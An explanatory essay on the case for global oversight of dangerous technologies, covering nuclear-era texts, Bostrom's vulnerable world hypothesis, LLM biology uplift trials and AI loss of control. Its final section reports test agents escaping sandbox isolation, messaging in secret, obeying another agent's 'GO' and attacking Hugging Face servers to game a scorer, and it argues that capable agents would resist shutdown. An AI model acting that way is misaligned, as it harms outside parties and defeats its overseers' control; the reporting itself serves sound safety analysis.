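# The case for global oversight of powerful technologies as protection from machines and from ourselves

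## What the argument claims and where it came from

Global oversight of a technology means supervising it across national borders. It can range from a shared register of accidents to a worldwide ban backed by inspectors. Supporters argue that it is needed because a few inventions can now injure people everywhere, while each state's power to make and enforce rules mostly ends at its border. The argument's first major subject was nuclear weapons. Biological engineering came later, and the main case today is artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters want to protect people from machines and also from themselves, since people are among the sources of the danger.

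Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some technologies can cause irreversible harm on a very large scale.
2. People will misuse these technologies or make mistakes with them.
3. Some systems may also act against human intentions.
4. Separate states and firms cannot contain these dangers.
5. An international overseer could contain them.
6. The benefits of such an overseer would exceed its own dangers.
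7. Therefore, states should create one.

Premise 1 requires only the possibility of a catastrophe that leaves nobody alive to recover from it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories described this possibility in a warning about hydrogen bombs, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). (Pugwash is a series of arms control conferences that began two years later.) The signatories wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if bombs killed everyone in London, New York and Moscow. They were more afraid that radioactive dust from a war with many such bombs might leave no survivors. They did not claim that this would happen, but the experts they cited thought it was possible and that no one could rule it out.

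Premise 2 seems almost trivially true, since it also applies to kitchen knives. It supports the argument only when combined with premise 1 into the much stronger claim that someone will misuse or mishandle the technology badly enough to cause the irreversible harm. The AI case also needs premise 3, unlike the nuclear case.

Premises 4 and 5 are harder to reconcile than they look. If rivalry and secrecy stop states from containing a danger one by one, they will also hinder states' attempts to build an overseer. A defender therefore has to name something the overseer would have that separate states lack. Even someone who grants all six premises can resist the conclusion, since another policy might do better still. Societies could put their effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and leave prevention as it is. That option is weak against harm that allows no recovery,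 so its merit depends largely on how literally one takes the word "irreversible" in premise 1.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Premises 2 and 3 cover three dangers that people often run together.

Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with a technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over seventeen years. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist. Someone with the same malice and a more powerful technology could kill many more people.

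An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by error, ignorance or failed safeguards. After the hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini Atoll, radioactive dust fell on Japanese fishermen and their catch. Although the explosion was deliberate, the testers did not mean to poison a fishing crew. Russell, Einstein and their co-signatories noted that the dust could travel much further than people had supposed.

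Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Sulleyman (2017), in *Without a ‘world government’ technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking*, quotes an analogy that the physicist Hawking gave in an online question session in 2015. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without any ill will towards ants, and a very capable AI with goals unlike ours could treat people the same way. Hawking said the real risk "isn't malice but competence". The analogy shows how such harm could happen without anyone intending it, but not how likely it is.

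Some dangers fit more than one category. Joy worried that microscopic machines that copy themselves might escape from a laboratory and consume the living world, a scenario that specialists had nicknamed "gray goo". It would begin as an accident and become impossible to stop, even though no intelligent system was involved.

The distinction is still useful, because a remedy for one danger can be useless against another. Keeping a dangerous tool from malicious users helps prevent misuse, but it doesn't prevent loss of control if well-intentioned users can't control the tool either. Reports of other people's errors help careful operators avoid accidents, but they may also help malicious ones.

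### A scale of oversight

The word "overseer" in premise 5 could refer to a wide range of institutions, which can be ranked by how much they require states and firms to give up.

| Step | What states or firms do | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Report accidents, near misses and new dangers to one another | Some secrecy |
| Common tests | Put their systems through the same trials and compare results | The choice of their own yardstick |
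| Inspection | Let outsiders enter sites and check records | Privacy, and perhaps trade or military secrets |
| Licensing | Ask permission before they build or run certain systems | The freedom to go ahead on their own judgement |
| Prohibition | Stop certain work altogether | The benefits of that work along with its dangers |

An argument for one step does not automatically support the next. Suppose a laboratory leaks a pathogen through a faulty valve, and another laboratory had the same fault a year earlier and kept quiet. That is a good argument for shared reports, but not for requiring an international licence to run a laboratory. The case for a licence would need evidence of how much safety it would add once laboratories were already sharing reports, and what drawbacks it would have. Likewise, an opponent who shows that a worldwide ban would collapse has not refuted the case for a register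 of incidents.

People who agree about the danger stop accepting the argument at different steps. Joy wanted whole lines of research to stop. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the technologies were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Both men wanted some kind of restraint, so saying only that each "supports oversight" obscures their disagreement.

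The order of the steps does not match how hard they are to run. Joy argued that verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. A flat ban on something easy to recognise could therefore be simpler to check than a licence with many conditions.

### From the hydrogen bomb to world government

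Two of the founding texts appeared within weeks of each other in 1955, after the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy had failed. Neither text called for a body to oversee technology.

The Manifesto began as "Man's Peril", a talk Russell gave on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion would be a crucial first step away from the danger. The statement followed on 9 July 1955, and its goal was to abolish war. In Pugwash's text, the signatories admitted that this would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". But they called it an illusion to hope that war could be allowed to continue if governments banned modern weapons. Once war broke out, they reasoned, both sides would start building hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised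 in peacetime, because a side that built them would beat a side that did not. They would still have welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, "though only as a first step", because it would reduce tension and the fear of surprise attack.

The Manifesto is therefore an early source for the argument, but it fits awkwardly. Its signatories supply premise 1 and accept limits on sovereignty, but they expected the top step of the scale to fail under the strain it was meant to handle.

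The mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that room to expand had long been the industrial revolution's safety factor. Faster machines had mainly enlarged the area that large undertakings affected rather than shortened the time they took, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. For a century and a half there was always more area, and larger political units to go with it, but by 1955 the area had nearly run out. This gives premise 4 a mechanism that does not depend on weapons. Von Neumann expected states to intervene deliberately in the climate within a few decades, so that a measure in the Arctic might determine the weather in temperate countries. No state has done so on the scale he imagined. He also noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed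 the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and his point about effects crossing borders has held up very well for that kind of warming.

He disagreed with premise 2. He wrote that the crisis came from useful techniques that worked as intended on a planet too small for them, not from accidents or human error.

He nevertheless rejected a ban on dangerous technologies as a "pseudosolution", for three reasons. First, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that no one can "separate the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy, the nearest thing to such a separation, lasted perhaps five years at a time. Second, that closeness rewards cheats, so a ban would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority capable of it would have to be so far-reaching and perfect that its existence would mean the world's quarrels were already over. Third, a ban goes against the spirit of an industrial civilisation,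 which would accept one only after the disasters had happened.

The second reason matters most for premise 5. It is a good reason, but it applies less widely than it may seem. Von Neumann aimed it at prohibition, and a shared register of accidents doesn't need near-perfect enforcement. The reason also assumes that an authority is worth little if it misses some breaches. That is true where a single breach would be fatal, but not where each breach does limited damage, so the objection is strongest for the technologies that premise 1 describes. Von Neumann preferred the elimination of war but doubted that it would come soon, so he fell back on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought new political forms would be necessary but declined to design them in advance. The essay's closing passage, which his old institute reprints, names the human qualities that the task would require: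 "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

Forty-five years later Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the argument much of its modern form. The weapons of the twentieth century had needed rare materials or large facilities. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics would need mainly knowledge, which put "accidents and abuses" within reach of small groups. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, the products might also copy themselves, so one machine could become many.

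Joy then considered the alternatives and rejected two. He argued that escape into space would abandon most of humanity, and that defensive shields would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. The only option he saw left was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He recognized that this would require verification like that for a ban on biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale". It would cover cyberspace as well as laboratories, and would reduce people's privacy and freedom of action.

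Two things weaken Joy's case. He thought a breakthrough to molecular machines that could build almost anything was likely within twenty years, but that period has passed without one. The precedent he admired most, the American decision to give up biological weapons, was by his own description unilateral, and treaties came afterwards. This counts against an unqualified reading of premise 4. Joy also disagreed with von Neumann, holding that nuclear technology had divided reasonably well into civil and military uses and that the newer technologies would not. If he was right, success in the nuclear field would be a poor guide to what inspectors could do elsewhere.

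The cosmologist Martin Rees brought the theme to a wider public. The subtitle of his *Our final hour* (Rees, 2003) lists "terror, error, and environmental disaster", and the first two correspond to misuse and accident. The South China Morning Post's review, *Scientists*, highlights a passage with the same pairing, "malign intent" or "misadventure", and Rees's best-known estimate, that our civilisation has no better than even odds of lasting to the end of the century. Such figures are personal judgements and do not all measure the same thing. The philosopher John Leslie, whom Joy cites, put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, whereas Rees's estimate concerns the fall of civilisation, which could leave survivors.

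Rees extended the threat from states to individuals. Two superpowers could destroy civilisation in the last century, but in this one, according to the summary of his view in The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, any disaffected teenager might wreak havoc. If so, separate states will find the danger harder to contain, which strengthens premise 4. But an overseer would also have to watch nearly everyone instead of two governments, which weakens premise 6.

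Hawking raised both sides of that problem in March 2017. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop a robot uprising* explains that he was speaking to The Times of London to mark his Honorary Freedom of the City of London. He said humanity had to spot threats sooner and act before they got out of control. Washington Examiner's *Stephen Hawking floats a 'world government' to protect humanity from dangerous tech* quotes what he said next: "This might mean some form of world government. But that might become a tyranny." The headlines went further than Hawking, who offered world government as a possibility, immediately gave the main objection to it, and added that he was an optimist. The headline on Sulleyman's report was about technology destroying us without a world government, and the Monitor's was about a robot uprising, although the threats Hawking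 named in the quoted passage were nuclear and biological war.

The argument is still being made. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to open talks on a common international framework for handling AI's risks, as allAfrica reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

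## Why people are said to need protection from their own inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combines the argument's first two premises, about irreversible harm and about misuse and mistakes, into a single claim about where invention leads. He pictures human creativity as a hand drawing balls, each an idea or invention, from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything. If they keep drawing and hope for the best, they depend on the urn containing no black ball.

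### Easy nukes

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact about the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk in September 1933. Turning the idea into a weapon later proved to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. (They are not.)

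In Bostrom's hypothetical world, Szilard can't keep his discovery secret for long. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the knowledge. A government that believed him could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might be willing to confiscate glass and batteries. Scraps would remain everywhere, and extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would find them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and risk execution on the spot for keeping forbidden materials.

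The point of the story is that people in 1945 owed much of their safety to the difficulty of making nuclear bombs, a physical fact that nobody had chosen or known in advance. Because the bombs are hard to make, only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had one. The story is not evidence that an easier way to make them exists.

Bostrom states the hypothesis itself as a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

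- States cannot police preventively well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

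"Semi-anarchic" may sound like a description of failed states, but well-run countries qualify too. They all try to prevent murder, and murders still happen.

He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

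Neither of these events has to be irreversible. Bostrom set his threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and a disaster needn't kill everyone to do that. The lower threshold makes his hypothesis easier to believe, but the hypothesis therefore supports only a weakened version of the first premise. A world that had lost 15 per cent of its people might recover, so its preparations for recovery would matter a great deal.

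He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, saying only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by what leads people to bring about the devastation.

In what Nick Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can achieve it. The standard example is "easy nukes," nuclear weapons that are simple to make. How easy destruction must be depends on how much damage one success does. Bostrom compares two technologies that would each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. If the result is one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point, he would expect devastation within a few years, because one success anywhere is enough.

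In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. An example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower expected the other to retaliate if attacked, partly because nobody could reliably find all the submarines that carried missiles. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation. Mutual fear could then have been enough to start a war, even if nobody involved was mad or unusually wicked.

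In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so that the world faces warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. He also gives an abstract version, in which an action saves each person who takes it some fraction of their yearly income, but civilisation collapses if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people. If people became more altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them instead of 1, this would prevent collapse only if the saving lay between those two figures.

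In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people devastate civilisation by accident. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analysed this possibility consider the risk negligible.

The premise about misuse and mistakes covers Type-1 (misuse) and Type-0 (accident), but not the two types that work through incentives. In those cases, sane people use a technology as its makers intended, for reasons that most others would recognise, and still cause devastation. Von Neumann made much the same diagnosis in 1955 when he blamed the crisis of his day on useful techniques that worked. A defender of the argument should therefore widen the premise to include the incentive cases. Protecting people "from themselves" also describes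 these cases most literally.

### Honest mistakes

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows that experts can miss something important. American scientists calculated that their new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the scientists had assumed that only one would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more. As Bostrom recounts, the blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind as well as the Japanese fishermen whom Russell and Einstein mentioned a year later.

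The miss matters mainly because it fell far outside the scientists' own margin of error. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations. They indicated that this would not happen, and the first nuclear test in 1945 proved them right. Bostrom thinks people were lucky that the faulty calculation was the one about lithium rather than the one about the atmosphere.

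An estimate of a very small risk is only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that physicists put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their analysis has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the risk the physicists reported.

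Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it results from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. The atmosphere case might not have qualified. If the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition, the leaders of the bomb project might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get there first, and that would make it a problem of incentives. The condition is awkward for supporters of oversight, because in a pure Type-0 case even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, wrongly judging that the benefits outweighed the risks.

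It follows, although Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, that agreement among all the world's governments would not prevent a pure accident if they all relied on the same mistaken analysis. Somebody would need to check the analysis independently and have the power to delay the work. Repeating the calculation wouldn't be enough, since a second team that shared the assumption about lithium would also have predicted 6 megatons. Coordination becomes useful once a checker has found a danger, because one laboratory's caution achieves little if another goes ahead.

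### One success among many attempts

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, but in a large population some do. The religious group Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist organisation Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them if they had succeeded.

The following numbers are illustrative. Ten million people have the skill and equipment for a devastating attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to carry one out. The expected number of attackers is

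10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

The chance that there happen to be none at all is about 1 in 22,000.

Now let n be the number of attempts, and let q be the chance that any given attempt succeeds despite everything the authorities do. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

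1 − (1 − q)^n.

With ten attempts, authorities who stop 90 per cent of attacks still face a 65 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If they stop 99 per cent, the chance is a little under 10 per cent. To hold it to 1 per cent, they have to stop about 99.9 per cent, since 0.999^10 is about 0.99. If a new group of ten attackers appeared every year, a yearly risk of 1 per cent would add up to a 63 per cent chance of at least one success within a century.

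The same formula applies to people who mean well. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step alone, the chance that someone takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. He and two colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse" when the actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently. If twenty scientists each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous finding was safe to publish, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them published it. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's writer believed that secrecy was part of the danger.

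The 99.9 per cent figure depends on two assumptions that deserve suspicion. One is independence. Attackers may all need to get past the same obstacle, in which case they tend to fail together or succeed together. At the extreme, where all ten attempts share one fate, the chance of any success is simply q, and stopping 99 per cent would be enough. (The remaining 1 per cent would then bring ten successful attacks at once.)

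The other assumption is that ten million people are capable of the attack. If only ten thousand were, the expected number of attackers would be 0.01, and the chance of at least one attempt would be about 1 per cent, even without any policing. Reducing the number of capable people by 99.9 per cent would lower the expected number of successful attacks as much as stopping 99.9 per cent of attempts. So the case for extreme measures against misuse depends heavily on how many people can do the harm and whether new tools are increasing that number.

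### What novices managed in a laboratory

Biology is the field where researchers have tried hardest to measure how much a new tool helps novices, and the tool they tested was the large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The effect is large for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. The LLM users were 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

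AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of a virology troubleshooting test and novices with LLMs scored 28 per cent, while the latest models on their own scored between 55 and 61 per cent.

Laboratory work differs from answering questions, and small pilots had already studied it. One was *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), whose participants were Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger randomised trial of 153 people with minimal experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the leading LLMs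 of mid-2025, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. LLMs may have helped with intermediate steps. On 21 of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the LLM group succeeded. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they added afterwards, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. Under their model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74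 and 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

The trial had little power to detect the effects in dispute. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. But so few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one.

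The result is still informative, partly because so few people predicted it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reflections by a member of the trial team, who writes that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The writer also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in practice, since many participants may be slow to learn how to use it. Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image to the model. A trial of novices also does not measure how much AI helps a team of experts, who start much closer to being dangerous.

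The 6.6 per cent may be the more useful number for the worked example, because it means that five beginners finished the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI. According to METR, the ability of novices had been a major point of disagreement. Finishing these tasks is still very far from making a weapon, since Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one procedure. The calculation also depends on malice, which they did not measure.

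The models in the trial are now well over a year old. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks to find where the mid-2025 models failed to help. It concentrates on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having completed this step, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had started lab work with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is a success rate of 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent by the original count. Bad advice from the models therefore explains more of the failures than the first analysis suggested, and poor lab skills explain fewer.

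The 41 per cent is an upper figure, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so future trials could show a larger effect. They assessed the quality of advice and did not test new novices in a laboratory, but their evidence is still a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

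### Doubts about the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson questioned more generally whether small groups could do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, as many people in technology were warning. He had yet to see anyone produce a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality climbed faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were only as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

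This is a strong objection to anyone who claims that the world is already sliding towards easy nukes. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom, who doesn't need a slide. A black ball would be a sudden break, and the series could look flat until the day somebody drew it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, was certain the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also sketches an imaginary planet with magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was until they had learned enough chemistry to start one, and that fire could spread across the sand and consume everything in its path. (He has made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

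If a flat record doesn't count against the hypothesis, as this reply to Hanson implies, it is hard to say what would. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even a catastrophe would not prove that catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. As a rough opposite he proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. He sees a continuum between the two and complains that many enthusiasts for technology assume the friendly end without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, but it is not a reason to assume the other end.

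Hanson also worries about what people do in that state of ignorance. He suspects that extreme and unlikely scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every extreme story in which too little government ends the world, somebody can tell one in which too much government does. He thinks existing institutions handle such scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios like those that frightened Joy. His warning is a reason to doubt Bostrom's general remedy of intensive surveillance and strong global governance. It has less force against measures that would be worthwhile even if the urn held no black ball.

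The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to comparing invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. He argues that inventors develop, test and improve technologies, and that each step builds on ones that already exist or are within reach. He concludes that researchers could map the tree of possible technologies in advance, identify the dangerous ones, the black balls, and avoid developing them. He answers the objection that this is impossibly complex by saying that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them.

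This proposal has some merit, and Bostrom himself suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour. But it runs into Szilard's problem, because a map detailed enough to steer responsible researchers away from a black ball would also show everyone else where to find it. Bostrom also notes that risk assessment can itself increase risk by spreading dangerous information.

Ćirković also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual. He suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of the people in it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is thin evidence, but the idea is plausible enough to study.

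Even halving the residual might achieve little. Bostrom puts the reduction in Type-1 risk at perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is so small because the number of attackers needed for devastation is very uncertain. It could be one, a thousand or anything between, since nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers removes log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a step from the dangerous cases. That is about a tenth of those cases if the range covers three steps, and about a twentieth if it covers six.

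### Resilience instead of prevention

Societies could also accept that some dangerous inventions will spread and prepare to withstand them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend this approach for AI over trying to keep the technology in a few hands. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes defensive technology under the label "d/acc". Nielsen sees considerable overlap between Buterin's programme and Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development", which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first or soon after. Bostrom's examples of protective work include monitoring for disease outbreaks, stronger public health services and better air filters.

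The best argument for resilience comes from Nielsen's observation that how destructive a technology is depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building laws, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. In terms of the urn, the colour of a ball depends on which balls people have drawn before, so an invention that would have been black in one century might be grey in the next.

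Resilience also reduces the chance that attacks will cause devastation. The probability of at least one success matters so much only because a single success is supposed to be fatal. Consider again the example of ten attackers and authorities who stop 90 per cent of attempts, but suppose that civilisation could absorb two successful attacks but not a third. The chance of devastation falls from 65 per cent to 7 per cent, even though the authorities still stop the same share of attempts.

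The standard reply is that some harms spread too fast for defences that people start building only after an attack. If a new disease started with 100 cases and doubled every five days, it would double twenty times in 100 days and reach about 105 million cases. A vaccine developed in 100 days, which would be very quick, would come too late for most of them.

The same exponential growth makes defences that are already in place more valuable. If clean air in buildings and early detection lengthened the doubling time to ten days, cases would double only ten times in those 100 days, to about 100,000. Halving the speed of spread cuts the total a thousandfold. Both case totals ignore immunity and changes in people's behaviour. So resilience can still work despite the reply, but the money has to be spent beforehand, on measures that work against diseases nobody has identified yet.

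There may be no protection against some dangers. Bostrom doubts that protection against nuclear weapons is possible, and thinks destruction may keep its advantage over defence in some fields however far technology advances. No preparation would help against an experiment that destroys the planet.

Someone also has to pay for the defences. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute, and that markets supply too little of such goods. He thinks neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved this problem. One classic remedy is to tax technologies that harm bystanders, and Nielsen wonders about an "AI danger tax". A national tax would leave part of the problem untouched, because an outbreak can start in whichever country has the weakest monitoring. Even a country with good filters and laboratories gains or loses weeks depending on how soon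 its neighbours report their first cases. So even a policy of pure resilience needs shared information, the mildest form of global oversight.

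## What autonomous machines add to the case

The dangers described so far all begin with a person who attacks, makes a mistake or follows an incentive. Premise 3 adds that some systems may also act against human intentions. These systems are AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks, choosing their own steps without a person approving each one. Supporters long had to defend this premise mostly with theory. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents had attacked outsiders during tests, so the theory can now be checked against actual incidents.

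### The argument for loss of control

The argument has five steps.

1. Developers train an agent to score well on tasks, but the score captures only part of what they want.
2. Access, information and computing power help with almost any difficult task. An agent that is good at completing tasks will therefore tend to seek them, and to keep them, even if nobody asked it to.
3. As agents become more capable, they can obtain these things despite safeguards.
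4. People supervise agents less closely as the agents prove useful.
5. Eventually an agent acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. An agent that has to fetch a password-protected document needs the password simply to complete its task. By the same reasoning, a very capable agent would resist a shutdown, since it can't finish a task once someone has switched it off. Step 5 also requires that agents' abilities grow faster than people's means of containing them, so it doesn't follow from the other four steps alone.

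### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it left out safeguards that its public products have.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had discovered how to leave one another messages on an internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. An unreleased research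 model drove most of the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the test's designers had unknowingly included broken ones. No OpenAI model had solved any of 198 tasks in the 898-task test, and 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board during the attack were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the exercise, but they had read about the test online and inferred that the scorer would also check their method. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

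The agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators useful evidence of their motives, though not a complete record of what drives a model. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

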